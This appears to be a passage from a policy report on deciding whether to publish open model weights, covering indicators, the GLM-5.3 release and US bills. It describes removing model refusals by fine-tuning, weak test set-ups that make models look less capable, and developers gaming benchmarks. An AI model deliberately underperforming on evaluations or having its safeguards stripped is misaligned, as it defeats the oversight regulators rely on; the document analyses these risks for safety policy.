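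A rebuttable presumption makes the developer supply the evidence, as the EU's does for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. For models just below that threshold, the Commission has to justify designating them. Legislators could extend the presumption to models distilled from a covered model and let the developer rebut it with capability tests. Someone other than the developer would have to run or check those tests, because otherwise the developer could rebut the presumption with a weak one.

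Outside testing is the most direct remedy for weak elicitation and selective reporting, as long as the testers have enough time, enough skill, and the exact weights that the developer plans to publish. Singh and colleagues warn that the version of a model on a leaderboard may not be the one the public gets. Outside testers can also introduce errors. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Chatbot Arena among the evaluators that hide part of their process, and warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular there.

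Unannounced tests make it harder to prepare a model for particular questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that regulators keep hidden test sets. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question, so a hidden test can leak. According to Singh and colleagues, companies that connect their own hosted models to Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts sent to them, while companies whose models run elsewhere may be able to request only 20%. Testers can run open-weight models on their own machines without showing the developer the questions. Even so, a regulator that uses the same hidden test for years should expect it to leak.

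Using several indicators makes gaming harder if exceeding any one threshold triggers a duty, because the developer then has to lower every indicator that is too high. If the duty applies only when all the thresholds are exceeded, lowering one indicator is enough to avoid it. It also helps to choose indicators that react differently to the same trick. Distillation lowers parameter count and counted compute, but it also makes the model cheaper to run, which a reviewer would treat as a warning. Capability scores and cost per task can both be gamed with a weak test set-up, which makes the model look less able and more expensive to misuse.

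## Combining the indicators in a release decision

Every indicator does badly on at least one of the three tests, so a reviewer has to combine several. The table rates each indicator as good, fair or poor. These ratings are judgements, and another reviewer could reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Indicator | Can people measure it? | Is it hard to game? | Does it predict hazard? |
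|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Good: anyone can count published weights | Poor: distillation shrinks a model but keeps much of its ability | Poor: small new models match much larger old ones |
| Training compute | Fair: developers can estimate it before training, but outsiders depend on their figures | Poor: the compute used to train a teacher model doesn't count | Fair for models that used very different amounts, poor for similar ones |
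| Capability as released | Fair: many tests are cheap, but good ones need specialists | Poor: a weak test set-up lowers the score | Fair: it measures skill directly, but refusals can hide the skill |
| Capability after modification | Poor: it takes a skilled team with early access to the weights | Fair: a half-hearted attack lowers the score, but outside testers can repeat the work | Good: it comes closest to what attackers would get, though written tests can overstate practical help |
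| Effort to modify | Fair: attacks on refusals are cheap to run, but someone may find an easier one later | Poor: weak attacks make safeguards look strong | Poor for refusals, which nearly every model loses cheaply; fair for missing abilities |
| Running cost | Good for hardware needs, fair for cost per completed task | Fair: it depends on assumed hardware and prices, which outsiders can check | Poor alone: it shows who could use a model, not what the model can do |
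| Training data | Poor: the weights don't reveal it | Poor: a vague claim of filtering costs nothing | Fair for specialised knowledge such as dangerous biology, poor for hacking |

The indicators that are easiest to measure tend to be the worst predictors of hazard. A reviewer can therefore use them to choose which models to examine, then run the more demanding tests only on those models.

### The order of work

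**Choosing models to examine.** Training compute and size come first because a developer knows both before training ends. A model should go forward if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training compute is above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the 2026 equivalent of a filter that would have selected DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 14B a year earlier.
- It has more than 100 billion parameters in total, because total size is a fair guide to how many facts a model knows.
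- Its developer distilled it from a model that meets either of those conditions.
- It does well on a cheap test of general ability or hacking.

Meeting one condition is enough because no later test can correct a miss at this stage. The cheap test is meant to catch models made by methods nobody anticipated. Updated models must go through the filter again. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release.

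The reviewer tests the selected models, with their refusals removed, on biology and hacking tasks. If a model's score is below the dangerous level even after a generous allowance for error, the reviewer can approve the model without further work.

For the remaining models, a skilled team tests the worst case by fine-tuning the weights on harmful tasks and adding tools and relevant documents. The reviewer compares the result with a fixed dangerous level, and with the best existing open model after the same treatment. The release decision should normally depend on the fixed level. The comparison with the open model shows the marginal risk, and it can justify an exception if an equally capable model that is just as cheap to run and adapt is already public.

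Evidence about the training data and the effort needed to modify the model should change the allowance for error, not the measured score. If auditors have checked the data filter and the model relearns very little at any budget they tried, the reviewer has less reason to fear a hidden ability and can use a smaller allowance. An unverified claim that the developer filtered its data does not justify a smaller allowance.

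Running cost comes last in the assessment because it helps to choose the form of access. If a hazardous model fits on a gaming card, almost anyone can run it once one approved user leaks the weights, so hosted access is much safer than gated downloads. Fewer people could run leaked weights if the model needed dozens of data-centre chips.

### Three invented models

These models and all their scores are invented. The dangerous level on both tests is 45%, and each score has a standard error of 3 points.

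| | Small model | Mid-sized model | Very large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer made it | Distilled from a strong closed model | Filtered hazardous biology out of all training data | Ordinary training, mixture of experts |
| Total parameters | 12 billion | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion (40 billion active) |
| Training tokens | 12 trillion | 25 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
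| Hacking score, as released | 41% | 20% | 22% |
| Hacking score, worst case | 53% | 24% | 25% |
| Biology score, as released | 15% | 12% | 24% |
| Biology score, worst case | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| Memory at 4 bits | 6 GB | 35 GB | 600 GB |

The best existing open model scores 38% on hacking and 28% on biology after the same modification.

| Rule | Small model | Mid-sized model | Very large model |
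|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back above 100 billion parameters | Publish | Publish | Hold back |
| Examine above 10²⁵ FLOP | Publish unexamined | Examine | Publish unexamined |
| Hold back at 45% or more, as released | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Combined procedure | Hosted access only | Publish after an audit of the data | Publish |

The size rule holds back a harmless model and lets the small, hazardous one through. The compute rule flags the mid-sized model for examination, though it has no special skill at hacking, and misses the small model because the compute total excludes the teacher's compute. The capability rule passes the small model because its score as released is 4 points below the dangerous level.

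Under the combined procedure, all three models go forward for testing, the small one only because of its teacher model and its hacking score. After modification, its score is above the dangerous level before any allowance, and 15 points above that of the best open model. It runs on an ordinary gaming card. If an attempt at a hacking task costs $2 and succeeds one time in ten, a success costs $20 on average. Hosted access lets the developer filter requests while security teams can still use the model.

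The mid-sized model is the closest call. Its worst-case biology score is 30%. Adding 6 points for chance and 10 for ability the testers may have missed gives 46%, just over the limit. If auditors confirm that the filter worked, and the model barely improves as they spend more on retraining, the reviewer might cut the 10 points to 4. The total is then 40%, and the developer can publish the model. The size of that cut is a judgement, and here the decision depends on it, so the reviewer should settle the rule for making such cuts before seeing the scores.

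The very large model's highest score is 27%, on biology. With the full allowance, that becomes 43%, so its developer can publish the model without any evidence about the data.

A capability rule with the same 16-point allowance would have flagged the small model, at 57%. But for the mid-sized model it would have used a biology score of 12%, less than half of what an attacker could reach. The examples were chosen so that the rules give different results, so they show how each rule can fail but not how often.

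### Published schemes

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights if the risk is broadly acceptable, including the risk from versions that others have fine-tuned for harm. A yellow model needs safeguards and a restricted or staged release. A red model has crossed the framework's threshold for unacceptable risk, so the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

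The zones have no numerical limits for open weights. Developers judge a model overall by its abilities, who could misuse them, the setting in which people will use it, and society's capacity to absorb harm. A model could therefore be acceptable in a country where firms screen orders for synthetic DNA but not in one where they don't. Since published weights reach every country, a careful developer would have to base the decision on the less prepared ones.

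The yellow zone also includes options that protect people for very different lengths of time. Gated access can last for years, while a staged release that ends in a public download protects people only until the last stage.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort systems into learning, exploration and frontier tiers. Open weights suit the learning tier, developers may open or gate models in the exploration tier, and frontier models should not be freely downloadable. Reviewers rate each system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest of the four ratings sets its tier. Training compute can only set a minimum tier, and a developer can't get a powerful system into a lower tier by calling it educational.

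Because one high rating is enough to flag a model, this rule is hard to game, but it produces more false alarms. If each of the four ratings wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, and the errors were independent, about 34% of harmless models would be flagged at least once (1 − 0.9⁴). Real errors probably overlap, so the true share would be lower, though still above 10%.

Two of the ratings also fit open weights poorly. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start other agents. Anyone can build an agent around published weights, so reviewers would have to rate the most autonomous system that users could make. If testers had shown that a model's safeguards can be removed, Toh and Jain would also give it the narrowest access in its tier or temporarily move it up a tier. Hossain and colleagues removed the safeguards of all 21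 models they tested, so this condition would affect almost every open model, including harmless ones meant for schools.

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers may open a model only as far as they can demonstrate its safety. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models could stay open, but developers would offer the strongest ones only to verified researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data, or in sandboxes where people can work with a model without getting its weights. The plan uses size only as an imperfect proxy and sets no numerical thresholds, so it mainly specifies who should do the measuring. It also acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

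### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best-known recent case of a developer delaying open weights for safety reasons. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI hardware, quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Yet Z.ai's reported score on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. On ExploitGym, another test, the model completed 105 tasks within two hours, up from 29. A rule based on base model size would have treated the two versions alike.

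Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and began selling hosted access immediately. It limited sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

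Two weeks was too little time for the repairs needed. When Z.ai announced the model, the company and its partners had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects and publicly disclosed only 53 of them. Most of the rest were still under embargo while the projects prepared fixes. A developer who delays weights to protect software could tie the release date to the number of flaws repaired instead of a fixed period.

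Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after the weights were public. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also found that users could weaken the model's refusals while keeping most of its other abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but anyone with the weights can repeat these tests.

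The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights are also public, combined two known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Flash has 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes, the full memory of two H100 chips.

Under the combined procedure, GLM-5.3 would have needed a worst-case test before Z.ai set a release date for the weights. Its ExploitBench score was far above the 32% that British and American government testers had measured for Kimi K3, so on that test it greatly extended what open models could do. Z.ai delayed the release by only two weeks. Whether it should have withheld the weights permanently depends on what level of capability is dangerous and how valuable the model is to defenders.

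### Who should decide

On Anthropic's website in July 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, where alignment means whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

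His post responded to an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Its main safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers find more flaws than a few companies can.

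Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the public argument suggested. Neither wants a ban, and both want targeted measures against the unlawful copying of closed models. They disagree about whether openness favours defenders. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants to settle the question with pre-release tests.

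The letter's phrase "demonstrated harms" could include bad results in controlled tests, in which case the signatories could accept most of Amodei's proposal. It could also mean only harms that have already happened, in which case the protection would come after people had downloaded the weights.

Critics suspect Anthropic's motives. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* adds that OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights after signing the letter. Exempting weaker models answers part of this objection. However, a worst-case test requires a team that can train large models, which few small developers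 have. Publicly funded testers would remove much of the advantage this gives large companies.

Leading AI laboratories want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes granting this exemption in exchange for a commitment to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute's main concern is that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

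This plan would get models tested without forcing anyone to take part, but a laboratory that didn't want the exemption could publish untested weights. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to pass a model on time, so they would need the power to delay a release without the laboratory losing its exemption.

By October, Anthropic had a draft bill. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then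 have to persuade a federal judge to suspend the model.

These are thresholds of harm, so someone still has to decide which test score makes 50 casualties foreseeable. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for open weights because an attacker may need months to modify a model and plan an attack. The danger may not look imminent on the day of release, and a court order after that day would come too late. The draft has evaluators assess companies periodically, so a developer could publish weights between assessments. Evaluators would have to assess open-weight models before each release.

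Members of Congress have since proposed stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills in early December. The table adds Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, under government safety standards |
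| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, by refusing the approval that each release would need |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the companies may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The MONITOR Act would suit irreversible releases best, because the developer needs an answer before it publishes. The SAFE AI Act would also test models before release, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months on hacking tasks. If that gap holds, people could download models as good at hacking as today's best closed ones well before those measures apply. The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place,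 unlike Anthropic's draft and the original FRONTIER Act.

### Developers outside any one country's reach

The US government's existing programme for testing advanced models is voluntary. In August 2026, officials told American companies that it would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Government testers therefore have no routine way to examine these models before attackers can access them.

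A national law can penalise companies that do business in the country, but developers elsewhere can still publish weights that anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* points out that a model one company considers too dangerous to open can resemble one that another company publishes freely. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher on a set of general benchmarks.

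Amodei accepts that tests would work only if they were global and China's government took part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would also be a victim. The framework by Tse and colleagues is modest evidence for this, since a Chinese developer helped write it, and Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 followed some of the same practices. But both were voluntary, and a developer under commercial pressure could drop them.

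Governments can test a foreign model as soon as its weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. By then they can't stop the release, but they can tell software makers which flaws to fix and biosecurity agencies what to expect. Testing the strongest closed models for the same abilities would give governments earlier warning, because open-weight models may match any dangerous result within months.

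Hosting sites could also limit risky releases, wherever the developer is based. Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope could ask for a worst-case test result before listing a very capable model, and could remove versions made for harm. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when people upload modified copies, so the sites would have to check those too. A determined developer could still use a file-sharing network, but fewer people would find the model there.
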